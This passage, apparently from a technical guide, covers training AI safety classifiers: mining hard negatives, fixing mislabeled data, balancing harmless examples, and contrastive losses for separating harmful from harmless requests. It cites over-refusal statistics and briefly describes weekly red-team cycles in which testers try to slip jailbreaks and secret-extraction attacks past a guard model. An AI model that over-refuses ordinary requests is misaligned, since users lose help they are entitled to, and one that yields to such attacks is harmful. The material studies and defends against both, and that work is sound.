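or 83 times the share in the pool. If the developer adds all the candidates as harmless, the new training data will teach the classifier to pass 90 requests that it used to catch, along with anything similar.

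The 8.3% is the classifier's precision on the pool, so the contamination gets worse as the classifier gets better. Suppose retraining cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and leaves recall unchanged. A fresh pool of the same kind will then yield about 190 candidates, of which 90 (47%) are harmful. Skipping the check on this second batch because the first was mostly clean would do far more damage than skipping it on the first.

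Relabeling with language models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The three-model vote behind OR-Bench, which let through 16% of harmful prompts, would leave about 14 harmful requests among 973 accepted candidates. That is 1.5%, still 15 times the share in the original pool.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it relies on the same alarming words as the classifier, it will label the mined hard negatives harmful, and step 5 will add them to the training set with the wrong label. It is worth testing the relabeling model on a small sample first. When Astroware tried using a language model to check Amharic translations, the model rejected 29 of 30 translated harmful prompts as unfaithful, although manual review found them accurate. The company switched off the check for Amharic and several other African languages.

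People can do the relabeling at this scale. At a minute per request, 1,089 candidates would take one person about 18 hours.

Missed harm is much harder to find in ordinary traffic. In the example, 10 of the 98,911 requests that the classifier didn't flag are harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those requests at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the harmful ones. The loop for missed harm therefore starts with requests that are probably harmful, such as attacks by testers.

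Astroware collects such attacks in weekly cycles. For four days, outside testers try to get harmful requests past the guard to an AI agent. The company then spends three days retraining the guard on the attacks that worked. A language model judges whether the agent produced harmful content. For attacks that aim to extract a password or other secret, software checks for the exact text instead, because a language model might accept a secret that the agent made up. *HaloGuard 1.0* includes no results from these cycles, so it's unclear how much they help or how they affect false positives.

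### Estimating difficulty by repeated sampling

An answering model usually has no score to sort by, but researchers can get one by sampling many replies to the same request. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did this for 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They sampled 64 replies to each from Llama 3 8B and had three guard models vote on every reply. Their measure of difficulty was

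harmful rate = harmful replies / 64

The approach adapts a technique from computer vision that concentrates training on the images a model currently gets wrong. For 5,000 requests, it requires 320,000 replies and nearly a million verdicts.

Llama gave no harmful replies to 2,607 of the requests and only harmful replies to 5. Gupta and colleagues kept the other 2,388, because each had at least one harmful reply to correct and at least one safe reply to use as the training target. Most weren't especially hard, since a request needed only about 6 harmful replies out of 64 to be in the harder half.

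The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on either the hardest half of these requests or a random half. They also tried mixing each half with an equal number of harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks. The table shows the results in percent. The attacks and jailbreak-like prompts come from WildJailbreak, and the plain prompts come from a related dataset, WildGuardMix.

| Fine-tuning data | Attacks that succeed | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
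|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

A model trained only on harmful requests refused around 80% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks and about a third of plain harmless prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training set prevented many of these refusals. Adding the hardest half of the look-alikes cut refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts by 35 percentage points and raised the share of attacks that got through by 3 points.

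Most developers would accept this trade-off. But Gupta and colleagues go too far in calling the mixed results strictly better trade-offs, because both mixed versions let through more WildJailbreak attacks than their unmixed counterparts. Results on the WildGuardMix attacks are worse. The random mixed version failed more often than the original model did before fine-tuning (4.4% against 3.2%), and it also refused about twice as many jailbreak-like harmless prompts (39.8% against 20.2%).

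Choosing hard over random examples also involved a trade-off. In the mixed versions, the model trained on the hardest half let through 2.8 points fewer attacks than the one trained on the random half, but refused 19 points more jailbreak-like harmless prompts. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, with 3.4 points fewer attacks and 14 points more refusals. Gupta and colleagues accept that choosing the hardest prompts shifts the model towards safety rather than reducing both types of error. They used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

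The experiment may understate the value of hard examples, because it selected for difficulty only among the harmful examples. The researchers chose the harmless look-alikes at random, after a filter had removed the hardest ones. They sampled four replies to each look-alike and dropped it if the model refused all four times, since that left no helpful reply to train on. This removed about 9% of the look-alikes, the ones the model most needed to learn. A developer could keep them by having another model or a person write the replies.

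In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) applied repeated sampling to a guard model, also based on a Llama model, that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Its verdict on the same prompt can therefore vary. They generated four verdicts for each example in the WildGuardMix training set, and the guard was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They treated examples with two or three correct verdicts as difficult, added extra copies of them to the training set, and fine-tuned again.

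The average F1 score rose by about 0.5%, which is weak evidence that difficulty matters. The comparison had no version with extra copies of random examples, so the second round of training could explain the gain. The same researchers trained guards on four different random samples of 5,000 examples, and the guards' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Another guard, trained to give verdicts both with and without reasoning, scored 84.7 without extra difficult examples, compared with 84.8 for the guard that had them. When the researchers used the difficult examples for reinforcement learning instead, average F1 fell by 1.1%.

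Four verdicts are also too few to sort examples reliably. If the guard is right about a prompt 80% of the time, all four verdicts will be correct 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the "always correct" group must contain many uncertain cases.

Neither paper shows that hard examples beat random ones at the same false-positive rate. Random examples are also a strong baseline, since Sreedhar and colleagues found that a guard trained on 5,000 of them did as well as one trained on the full dataset. Mining still makes sense for finding specific errors, such as a topic that the guard always flags, but a developer should compare each mined batch with a random batch of the same size before paying for the next one.

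### When the label is the error

An example that a classifier gets wrong every time may be very hard or mislabeled. Sreedhar and colleagues tried to separate the two by leaving out examples that their guard got right at most once. This is a reasonable way to filter noise, but it also discards the guard's most consistent mistakes.

Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with the labels of its English test data, comparing each with Astroware's own policy. It judged that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard in 648 (45.6%), and left the rest undecided. The label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. These percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

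The published examples of wrong labels include requests for a joke about men, 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and a plan for world domination. The benchmark labels all three as harmful, but most people would probably agree with Astroware that they are safe. Another example is a Spanish query about how to "stalk" photos on Facebook, which Astroware considers safe because it is about viewing public photos. A developer with a strict policy on stalking could reasonably disagree.

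After correcting the labels, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the smaller guard a miss rate of 3.1% instead of 9.5%. There are two reasons to distrust the new figure. First, Astroware judged the labels itself, using the policy from which it had generated the guard's training data, so its judgments were always likely to match the guard's outputs. Second, it reviewed only cases where the guard's output differed from the benchmark's label. If a harmful prompt is marked safe in both, the case is never reviewed, even though correcting it would raise the miss rate. Astroware calls its corrected figures conservative because it didn't review every failure, but reviewing only failures can hardly worsen a guard's scores.

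The audit is more useful as a warning about mining hard cases without checking their labels. If a developer added 100 apparent misses from this test data to the training set as harmful, 77 would actually be harmless by Astroware's count, and the classifier would learn to refuse jokes and paraphrases. Far fewer of the false alarms were mislabeled, but only because annotators had already labeled those prompts safe. Raw traffic has had no such check, which is why the harmful share in the earlier example was 8.3% rather than 3%.

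Explanations can help catch bad labels, depending on how developers use them. Astroware asks a model to justify each label and flags the example if the model can't. Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the label and told it to explain why the label was right. This produces good training text when the label is correct, but when it's wrong, the guard may learn a fluent argument for the wrong answer. The researchers filtered out explanations that were repetitive or mentioned the supplied label, but acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly analyse whether the explanations were correct.

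Labels written by a model can cause errors even when they aren't the main labels. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label unsafe training examples for a small guard from Fastino Labs. The labels covered 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies, and the researchers describe this as weak supervision, meaning that the labels are only approximate. The guard treats a prompt as unsafe if it predicts any category of harm, even when its main output is "safe". This rule can only add flags, so errors learned from wrong category labels are likely to show up as false positives. The team considered a similar rule for jailbreak strategies but left it out of their main results, because using only the harm rule gave the best average F1.

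### Proportions

Suppose a developer has clean labels and wants fewer false positives. The obvious move is to add more harmless examples. Whether this improves the decision boundary depends on which examples they are, because the number alone mostly acts like a threshold. For a classifier that has fitted its training data well,

log odds of harm = log [P(request | harmful) / P(request | harmless)] + log (harmful examples / harmless examples)

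The first term measures how typical the request is of each class. The second depends only on the class sizes, so it is the same for every request.

If the developer triples the harmless examples by adding more of the same kind, the classifier's predicted odds of harm fall by a factor of three for every request. A request that used to get a 60% probability of harm (odds of 1.5) now gets 33% (odds of 0.5). The ranking of requests doesn't change, so raising the threshold would have had the same effect. The proportions matter more for an answering model, which normally has no threshold to adjust. Real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but when a new mix lowers both false positives and recall, there is good reason to suspect that it has only had the effect of a higher threshold.

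Extra harmless examples can also soon stop helping. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added refusal rules to a model without changing its weights. For each restricted topic, they trained up to about five artificial tokens that go before the user's request and make the model refuse that topic. The topics were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which a service for children might want to restrict. Once negative examples outnumbered positive ones, adding more negatives hardly reduced over-refusal.

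This is compatible with the formula if the remaining errors were confident ones. Doubling the harmless examples lowers a 99% probability of harm only to 98%, so the model would still refuse. Peng and colleagues argue that the better remedy is to get more information from each harmless example. They run the model with and without the extra tokens, and penalise any difference between its two probability distributions for each next word in the reply:

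penalty = KL(*p* without tokens ‖ *p* with tokens)

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. An ordinary fine-tuning example shows the model one good answer, whereas this penalty tells it to leave its whole range of likely answers alone.

With five tokens per topic and one topic restricted, the method refused 99.8% of the requests it should have refused and 4.3% of those it shouldn't. Ordinary fine-tuning refused 99.4% and 7.3%, respectively. The method improved on both error rates, but the two methods differ in more than the penalty. With two tokens per topic, the method's over-refusal rate was 7.1%.

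The finding about proportions is narrow because it comes from five topics, 1,800 training requests and one small Llama model. The negatives were also requests outside the restricted topic, rather than look-alikes such as a question about cooking with wine. More examples of an easy distinction soon stop helping, but the experiment doesn't test whether more hard negatives would help.

Too many harmless examples can reduce recall, as Astroware found when it added 46 languages to its training data. In an early mix, harmless translations made up 65.6% of the pool, and the guard caught fewer harmful requests on English tests, though *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't give the size of the drop. The company then capped the number of examples from each language except English, which brought harmless translations down to 44.7%. The formula predicts a loss of recall when harmless examples increase, so lowering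 the threshold might have recovered some of it.

Proportions can't explain every error, though. In a breakdown by language group, the smaller guard flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English and 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but 68.5% in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. Astroware partly attributes the higher rates to those last two groups having the smallest share of harmful training examples, but its own table lists shares of 28.7% for the Indian languages and 30.1% for the Southeast Asian ones, both higher than the 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A smaller harmful share should also lower scores. The company's other suggestion, adding more and cleaner harmless examples near the boundary in these languages, seems more likely to help.

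### Keeping ordinary traffic in the mix

Several rounds of mining can fill a training set with strange requests. Dropping the ordinary ones that the classifier already gets right is risky, as an experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows. They trained models on mixed sets of attacks and harmless look-alikes, with no plain harmless prompts. These models refused 14.3% and 16.7% of plain prompts, more than three times the original 4.5%. The model fine-tuned only on plain prompts refused 4.7%.

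In use, this increase would outweigh every other effect. If one harmless request in a hundred looks like a jailbreak and the rest are plain, the original model refuses about 4.7% of harmless requests and the version with the mixed hardest half refuses 14.6%. Nearly all of the extra refusals are of plain requests. Gupta and colleagues chose look-alikes over plain prompts because over-refusal is worst on prompts that resemble jailbreaks, but they didn't try a mix of all three kinds. Xue and colleagues needed only a few hundred look-alikes to stop a model from refusing school mathematics, so plain examples may not always be necessary, but it would be unwise to rely on that without measuring refusals of plain requests.

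How many ordinary examples a training set needs is an open question. Astroware aimed for 30% in an English-only version of its data. In the final multilingual version, everyday requests make up only 7.9% of the English part, and the company doesn't report separately how often the guard flags them. Astroware also steered many of these requests towards the wording of harmful ones, so they aren't entirely ordinary.

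The mining pool also needs ordinary traffic in every language and format the system serves, because mining only finds errors on the kinds of request in the pool. An early version of Astroware's guard flagged a Chinese sentence about the weather as harmful. Mining a pool of English security questions would never have found that error, however many rounds a developer ran.

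## How contrastive losses use hard negatives

Matched pairs and mining determine which requests a classifier trains on. Contrastive losses change what the classifier learns from those requests by comparing them with one another instead of scoring each one separately.

### What cross-entropy asks of a pair

Like a simple probe, a refusal classifier can compute the score *w* · *z* + *b* from a request's representation *z* and convert it to a probability of harm. Cross-entropy is low on a matched pair when the harmful request scores high and the harmless one scores low. The two representations can still be close together, because large weights turn a small distance into a large difference in score.

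Suppose both representations have length 1 and lie 0.1 apart in the direction of *w*. If *w* has length 100, the scores can be 5 and −5, which give harm probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. The loss is about 0.007 on each request, so there is almost nothing left to learn. Yet the two representations have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A rewording that shifts the harmful request's representation slightly more than 0.05 towards its partner will get the request past the classifier.

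This is an extreme case. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, and cross-entropy also changes the layers that produce *z*, which often moves the classes apart. But the loss doesn't require any particular distance between them.

In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) tested an image classifier for this weakness. They trained it with cross-entropy, replaced its last layer with random weights, and retrained only that layer. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7%, compared with 78.7% for their contrastive method. They concluded that cross-entropy had produced fragile representations. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because the original last layer had reached 77.1% with the same representations, so they contained useful information that the retrained layer didn't use.

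### Triplet loss

Contrastive losses work directly on the similarity between representations. The simplest one compares an anchor with a positive from its own class and a negative from the other, so another harmless request is a positive for a harmless anchor.

The triplet loss is

loss = max(0, sₙ − sₚ + *m*)

where sₚ is the anchor's cosine similarity to the positive, sₙ is its similarity to the negative, and *m* is the margin, the amount by which sₚ should exceed sₙ.

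The anchor might be a request for help burning down a warehouse, and the positive another arson request with a similarity of 0.8. With a margin of 0.3, a harmless question about home insurance with a similarity of 0.1 produces a loss of zero and has no effect on training. An investigator's question about a warehouse fire, with a similarity of 0.7, produces a loss of 0.2. Training then pushes the investigator's question away from the anchor and pulls the other arson request closer with equal strength.

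Most randomly chosen triplets soon have a loss of zero, so developers who use triplet loss nearly always have to search for hard ones. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier researchers found some negatives too hard to be useful and settled on "semi-hard" ones.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla and colleagues compare each anchor with every other example in the batch, the group of examples that the model processes in one training step. Their loss, known as SupCon, is

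loss for one anchor = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(sₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ) ]

P is the set of other examples in the batch from the anchor's class, and |P| is the size of that set. The first sum runs over P, and the sum in the denominator runs over every example in the batch except the anchor, from both classes. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how much differences in similarity matter. The total loss is the sum of the losses computed with each example as the anchor.

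Suppose there is only one positive. The loss is then

−sₚ/τ + log Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ)

A small increase in the similarity of one negative, sₙ, raises this loss at the rate

(1/τ) × exp(sₙ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ)

The second factor is the negative's softmax share, which is its fraction of the sum in the denominator. Since 1/τ is the same for every negative, training pushes each one away from the anchor in proportion to its share.

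The next table adds a pasta recipe, with a similarity of 0.0, to the arson example. Its last two columns show how the push divides among the three negatives.

| Negative | Similarity | Softmax share, τ = 0.1 | Share of the push, τ = 0.1 | Share of the push, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator's question | 0.7 | 26.9% | 99.7% | 64.6% |
| Insurance question | 0.1 | 0.07% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
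| Pasta recipe | 0.0 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

At the lower temperature, the positive accounts for the remaining 73% of the softmax. The investigator's question gets nearly all of the push because its weight is exp(7) = 1,097, while the insurance question's weight is exp(1) = 2.7. At a temperature of 0.5, these weights are exp(1.4) = 4.1 and exp(0.2) = 1.2, so the push is spread more evenly.

Khosla and colleagues also worked out how far each push moves the anchor's representation. Because representations have a fixed length, the movement includes a second factor:

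√(1 − sₙ²)

This factor is 0.71 for the investigator's question and close to 1 for the other two, so at τ = 0.1 it lowers that question's part of the movement only to 99.5%. But the factor is 0.14 at a similarity of 0.99 and zero for identical representations. The loss therefore does very little to separate a matched pair that the model can't tell apart, however large the pair's softmax share.

### Wrong labels get the same push

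The formula contains only similarities and labels, so it treats a mislabelled example the same as a real look-alike. If the request at 0.7 were another arson request mislabelled as harmless, it would get the same 99.7% of the push, and training would move it away from the requests it belongs with.

Mislabelled examples also tend to be among the most similar to the anchor, because they actually belong to its class. Suppose the batch contains the investigator's question and a mislabelled arson request whose similarity to the anchor is 0.9. At τ = 0.1, the mislabelled request receives 88% of the push and the investigator's question receives 12%.

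Cross-entropy is also vulnerable to wrong labels, but it computes the loss for each example separately, so a mislabelled example doesn't reduce the weight of correctly labelled ones in this way. Relabelling mined examples is therefore more important for a contrastive loss. Having someone read the negatives that receive the largest shares should also uncover wrong labels quickly.

### Positives in the denominator

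*Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that SupCon's denominator includes the anchor's own class, which can weaken the push on hard negatives. In the arson example, suppose the batch contains 100 other arson requests instead of one, each with a similarity of 0.8. The investigator's question still gets 99.7% of the push, but the total push is much smaller because the question's softmax share falls from 27% to 0.4%. A single hard negative in a large batch of otherwise easy examples may barely affect training.

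The denominator can also push members of the same class apart. Suppose an anchor has two positives, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the same three negatives as before. At τ = 0.1, the closer positive has a softmax share of 87%, more than the 50% that the loss assigns to each positive. Training therefore pushes the closer positive away from the anchor and pulls the other one in. This evens out similarities within the class but does not help separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

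### Circle loss

The triplet loss pulls the positive toward the anchor as strongly as it pushes the negative away, even when one of the two is already where it should be. *Circle Loss* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a positive and a negative that both have a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor. The positive is already fairly close, so the loss should mostly push the negative away.

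Their loss for one anchor is

loss = log [ 1 + Σₙ exp(γ αₙ (sₙ − Δₙ)) × Σₚ exp(−γ αₚ (sₚ − Δₚ)) ]

The sums run over negatives and positives. The scale γ does roughly the job of 1/τ. The targets are Δₙ = *m* for negatives and Δₚ = 1 − *m* for positives, so with *m* = 0.25, negatives should fall below 0.25 and positives should rise above 0.75. The weights αₙ and αₚ grow with the distance still to go:

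αₙ = max(0, sₙ + *m*)

αₚ = max(0, 1 + *m* − sₚ)

When both similarities are 0.8, αₙ is 1.05 and αₚ is 0.45, so the push on the negative is more than twice as strong as the pull on the positive.

For one positive and one negative at ordinary similarities, the formula simplifies to

loss = log [ 1 + exp(γ (sₙ² + (1 − sₚ)² − 2*m*²)) ]

The loss is named after the curve where the exponent is zero, which is an arc of a circle centered on the ideal point, with a similarity of 0 for the negative and 1 for the positive.

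The circle also discourages an inconsistency that the triplet loss permits. Suppose a fraud request has a similarity of 0.5 to a harmful example and 0.2 to a harmless one, while an arson request has similarities of 0.7 and 0.4. The triplet loss with a margin of 0.3 accepts both. A single similarity threshold for both topics would then have to fall between 0.4 and 0.5, which leaves little room for error.

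Sun and colleagues tested Circle loss on images. In one face recognition test, they set the threshold so that the system wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people. A small network trained with Circle loss recognised 86.78% of the true matches, compared with 84.23% for ArcFace, the best rival loss in that test. With a larger network, the gap was smaller, at 89.60% compared with 89.10%. Because the comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed, these are real improvements in the trade-off, but they come from faces rather than requests.

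### CoSENT loss

SupCon and Circle loss compare similarities that share an anchor. CoSENT loss, which Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, use to train a detector, compares whole pairs:

loss = log [ 1 + Σₚ Σₙ exp(λ (sₙ − sₚ)) ]

Here *p* runs over the same-class pairs in the batch, and *n* runs over the cross-class pairs, which have one harmful and one harmless request. Their similarities are sₚ and sₙ respectively, and λ sets the scale. The loss is low when every same-class pair is more similar than every cross-class pair. In the fraud and arson example, the loss would keep pushing the similarities apart, because the harmless arson question's similarity of 0.4 is too close to the fraud pair's 0.5.

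The table shows each loss for one positive with a similarity of 0.8, an easy negative at 0.1 and a hard negative at 0.7. The last column compares how strongly each loss pushes the two negatives away.

| Loss | With the easy negative | With the hard negative | Push on the hard one relative to the easy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, *m* = 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | All or nothing |
| SupCon, τ = 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.31 | About 300 times |
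| Circle, *m* = 0.25, γ = 80 | 0.0025 | 32.4 | About 1,100 times |
| CoSENT, λ = 10 | 0.0009 | 0.31 | About 300 times |

Loss values aren't comparable between rows because each loss has its own scale. SupCon and CoSENT give identical results here only because there is one positive and one negative.

### Reweighting hard negatives

Robinson and colleagues add an explicit weight to each negative in the denominator. In terms of cosine similarity, it is

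weight = exp(β sₙ/τ) / average of exp(β sₙ/τ) over the negatives

where β is zero for no reweighting and larger for more emphasis on hard negatives. If the weights stay fixed during each training step, the push on a negative is proportional to exp((1 + β) sₙ/τ). In the arson example with τ = 0.5, the investigator's question gets 65% of the push when β is 0, 87% when β is 1, and 96% when β is 2.

Lowering the temperature would have a similar effect on the negatives but would also change the positive's term, so reweighting gives the developer a separate control. Reweighting has little use at τ = 0.1, because the hardest negative already gets 99.7% of the weight.

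The method was designed for training without labels, where every other example in the batch serves as a negative, even if it belongs to the anchor's class. Same-class examples are often the most similar to the anchor, so a large β can hurt training. In tests on images, raising β didn't always help. When Robinson and colleagues used the true labels to choose positives, which also let them correct properly for same-class negatives, accuracy rose with β and then levelled off. Gradually reducing β to zero during training made the results less sensitive to its starting value.

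The benefits varied a lot between datasets. Compared with ordinary contrastive training, the method raised accuracy by 7.3 points on one image dataset, but on another its slight gain disappeared with more negatives. On sentences, it matched or beat the baseline on five of six tasks, but only when using the better of two β values for each task. On the sixth, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 89.2% with one value and to 88.7% with the other. These results are weak support for reweighting in a text classifier.

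Refusal classifiers are normally trained on labelled data. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Jiang, 2022) uses labels to restrict the reweighting to examples from the other class. This prevents correctly labelled members of the anchor's class from serving as negatives, but a mislabelled member will still be treated as a negative, and β will increase its weight.

### Building batches with hard pairs in them

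The SupCon loss already concentrates on the hard negatives in a batch, so Khosla and colleagues argue that explicit mining is unnecessary. But the loss can't use negatives that are missing from the batch. If the investigator's question is missing, the loss will mostly push away the insurance question, even though the model can learn almost nothing from it.

Random batching rarely puts both members of a matched pair in the same batch. With 100,000 training requests and a batch size of 256, the chance that a request's partner is in the same batch is 255 / 99,999, or about 0.26%. The two would share a batch about once in every 390 passes through the data. A developer who writes matched pairs should therefore put both members in the same batch.

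A more basic problem is that class imbalance leaves many random batches without the pairs a contrastive loss needs. If 1% of the training requests are harmful, 53% of random batches of 64 contain no harmful request, so there are no cross-class pairs to compare. Another 34% contain exactly one, so there is no second harmful request to pull it towards. Sun and colleagues fill each batch with a fixed number of classes and a fixed number of examples from each (16 classes and 5 examples in one experiment). A refusal classifier has only two classes, but a developer could sample by policy category instead, taking several harmful requests from each category along with the harmless requests paired with them.

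*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for image generators that uses batches in which each unsafe prompt is paired with a safe version, such as "a man gets murdered" with "a man gets kissed". No harmful concept appears twice in a batch. Otherwise, a second prompt about murder would count as a negative for the first.

Large models often have to train with batches that are too small for useful comparisons. A memory bank solves this by storing representations from earlier batches to compare with new ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses an effective batch size of 4 and a bank of 128 representations, balanced between harmful requests and harmless ones that models tend to refuse. The stored representations are slightly out of date because the model has changed since it produced them, but this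 needn't be a serious drawback. Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1% accuracy on images with a batch size of 256 and a memory of 8,192, compared with 78.7% with a batch size of 6,144 and no memory.

Training still needs to cover ordinary requests. When a batch contains a hard negative, SupCon at a low temperature barely pushes easy negatives away, so it does little to separate ordinary requests from harmful ones. Adding cross-entropy can help separate them.

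### Training with cross-entropy as well

A contrastive loss arranges representations but doesn't produce a probability of harm. Khosla and colleagues train in two stages. They first add a small network on top of the representations and apply SupCon to its output. They then discard that network, freeze the representations, and train a linear classifier on them with cross-entropy.

The alternative is to train with both losses at once:

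total loss = cross-entropy + *c* × contrastive loss

The constant *c* weights the contrastive part. Chen and colleagues use 0.1 when they combine a version of Circle loss with an answering model's usual training. Cross-entropy trains the model on what to answer or refuse, and the contrastive part keeps harmful and harmless requests apart.

A weight of *c* = 0.1 doesn't give the contrastive loss a tenth of the influence, because the two losses push with different strengths. With γ = 80 and *m* = 0.25, Circle loss pushes a hard negative at similarity 0.7 with a strength of 80 × (0.7 + 0.25) = 76 per unit of similarity, or 7.6 after weighting. Cross-entropy never pushes a binary classifier's score with a strength of more than 1 per example. These strengths are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which loss dominates. A developer should measure how much each loss changes the model's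 weights before choosing *c*.

A more orderly arrangement does not guarantee a much better classifier either. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, SupCon reached 78.7% accuracy with a standard network. The best published cross-entropy result with the same network and the same method of altering the training images was 78.2%. When Khosla and colleagues reused the networks on 12 other image datasets, SupCon averaged 84.27% and cross-entropy 84.67%.

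### When representations collapse

The worst failure is total collapse, in which every request gets the same representation. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) reports that SupCon collapses this way on two-class data when one class is much larger than the other. Many sets of requests have this imbalance, with far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Class imbalance may matter because it reduces how much the loss falls when the classes are separated. In a batch of 200 requests with identical representations, each anchor's loss is log 199 = 5.29. If the batch has 100 requests of each class, separating them perfectly at τ = 0.1 lowers the average loss by 0.70. If it has 2 harmful and 198 harmless requests, the same separation lowers the average by only 0.06. The loss falls sharply for the harmful anchors, but there are only two of them, and it barely changes for the harmless ones.

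Collapse is also hard to undo because the factor √(1 − s²) is zero when two representations are identical. Once all the representations coincide, the loss can't move any of them.

To detect collapse, a developer can track the average similarity within classes and between them. Both approach 1 when the representations collapse, but only within-class similarity should rise in healthy training. In a batch of 200 split evenly between two classes, the lowest possible SupCon loss is about log 99 = 4.6, so a loss that looks high may be close to the minimum. A loss stuck near log 199 = 5.29, its value when all representations are identical, suggests collapse.

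Balancing the batches is the obvious first remedy for class imbalance. *A Tale of Two Classes* also proposes two versions of SupCon for imbalanced data. Balancing changes the proportion of harmful requests the classifier sees during training, so the developer has to set the threshold afterwards on realistic traffic.

A second kind of collapse occurs within each class. Robinson and colleagues prove that when training uses an unlimited supply of the hardest possible negatives, the best arrangement puts each class at a single point and the points as far apart as possible. They see this as an advantage because even a simple classifier can tell the classes apart. But if all harmful requests share one representation, the representation no longer distinguishes fraud from weapons. One sign of this collapse is that a small classifier trained to predict the topic from the representation gets steadily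 less accurate.

### Temperature and margin

Khosla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 in all their main experiments and found that the best temperature could improve accuracy by nearly 3%. Lower temperatures emphasise hard negatives but make training less stable. At τ = 0.01, the weight of an identical example is exp(100), which is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic unless the software rescales it first. Even with rescaling, the loss pushes almost entirely on the hardest negative, so a few mislabelled requests can dominate training. Symptoms include sudden jumps in the loss and the same few requests repeatedly receiving the largest shares of the push.

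If the triplet loss's margin *m* is too small, training ends early. For example, if the arson anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive and 0.7 to the investigator's question, a margin of 0.05 gives a loss of zero, and the triplet stops pushing the anchor and the question apart. A developer would see the loss reach zero while matched pairs remain very similar.

In Circle loss, *m* has nearly the opposite effect. A smaller value is stricter, because positives must exceed 1 − *m* and negatives must fall below *m*. At *m* = 0.05, all members of a class need similarities above 0.95, which pushes the class toward a single point. Sun and colleagues found that on face recognition, values from −0.05 to 0.25 all beat the best results of two rival losses. But images of one person's face should have almost the same representation, so this range may not suit a class as varied as harmless requests.

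### One cluster for everything harmless

In face recognition, each class is one person, but a refusal classifier's negative class contains pasta recipes, tax questions and malware analysis, which have nothing in common except that the system should answer them. The usual two-class setup still treats any two harmless requests as positives for each other and pulls their embeddings together. Qiu and Li train their detector this way.

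A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose a share *h* of each representation's squared length encodes whether the request is harmful, and the rest encodes its topic. Two harmless requests on unrelated topics then have a similarity of *h*. A matched pair agrees on topic and disagrees on harm, so its similarity is

(1 − *h*) − *h* = 1 − 2*h*

The two harmless requests are more similar than the matched pair only if *h* exceeds one third, which is a reasonable requirement. But Circle loss with *m* = 0.25 has a target similarity above 0.75 between all harmless requests, so *h* must exceed three quarters. This leaves little space for the topic, even though a policy may be stricter on some topics than on others.

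CoSENT and Circle loss also pull hardest on the least similar positives. With λ = 10, a pair of harmless requests with a similarity of 0.1 gets 99.9% of the pull when the only other same-class pair has a similarity of 0.8. Most of the pull therefore goes to the harmless pairs with the least reason to be close, such as a recipe request and a tax question. SupCon spreads the pull more evenly, because no positive can receive more than 1/|P| of it.

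The classifier may learn to cluster familiar harmless topics without learning what makes a request harmless. A question about a new topic, such as beekeeping, could then land anywhere in the embedding space, so the false-positive rate would probably be low on topics in the training data and much higher on new ones. A developer can check for this by leaving whole harmless topics out of training and comparing the false-positive rate on those topics with the rate on the rest.

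One remedy is to use several prototypes for each class. After training, Qiu and Li group the harmful and harmless examples into clusters and take the centre of each as a prototype. They score a new request by its distances to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and the nearest harmless one, *d*₀:

score = exp(−*d*ₕ/T) / [ exp(−*d*ₕ/T) + exp(−*d*₀/T) ]

where T controls how sharply the score changes. A recipe only has to be near other recipes, or some other harmless group, to get a low score. But the prototypes come after the contrastive training, which has already pulled all harmless requests together, so they can only use whatever differences between topics have survived. Treating harmless requests as positives only when they share a topic would address the problem earlier.

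Liu and colleagues give each forbidden concept its own anchor, which avoids a general harmful cluster. The anchor for "murder" is the representation of that word, and its positive is an unsafe prompt about murder. The negatives are the safe version of that prompt and all the other prompts in the batch. The filter blocks any prompt that is close enough to a concept on a list, which the operator can edit without retraining. A refusal classifier could similarly use one anchor for each policy category. Overlapping categories would be a problem, because a prompt about stabbing someone to death counts as a negative for "murder" if it is labeled "stabbing".

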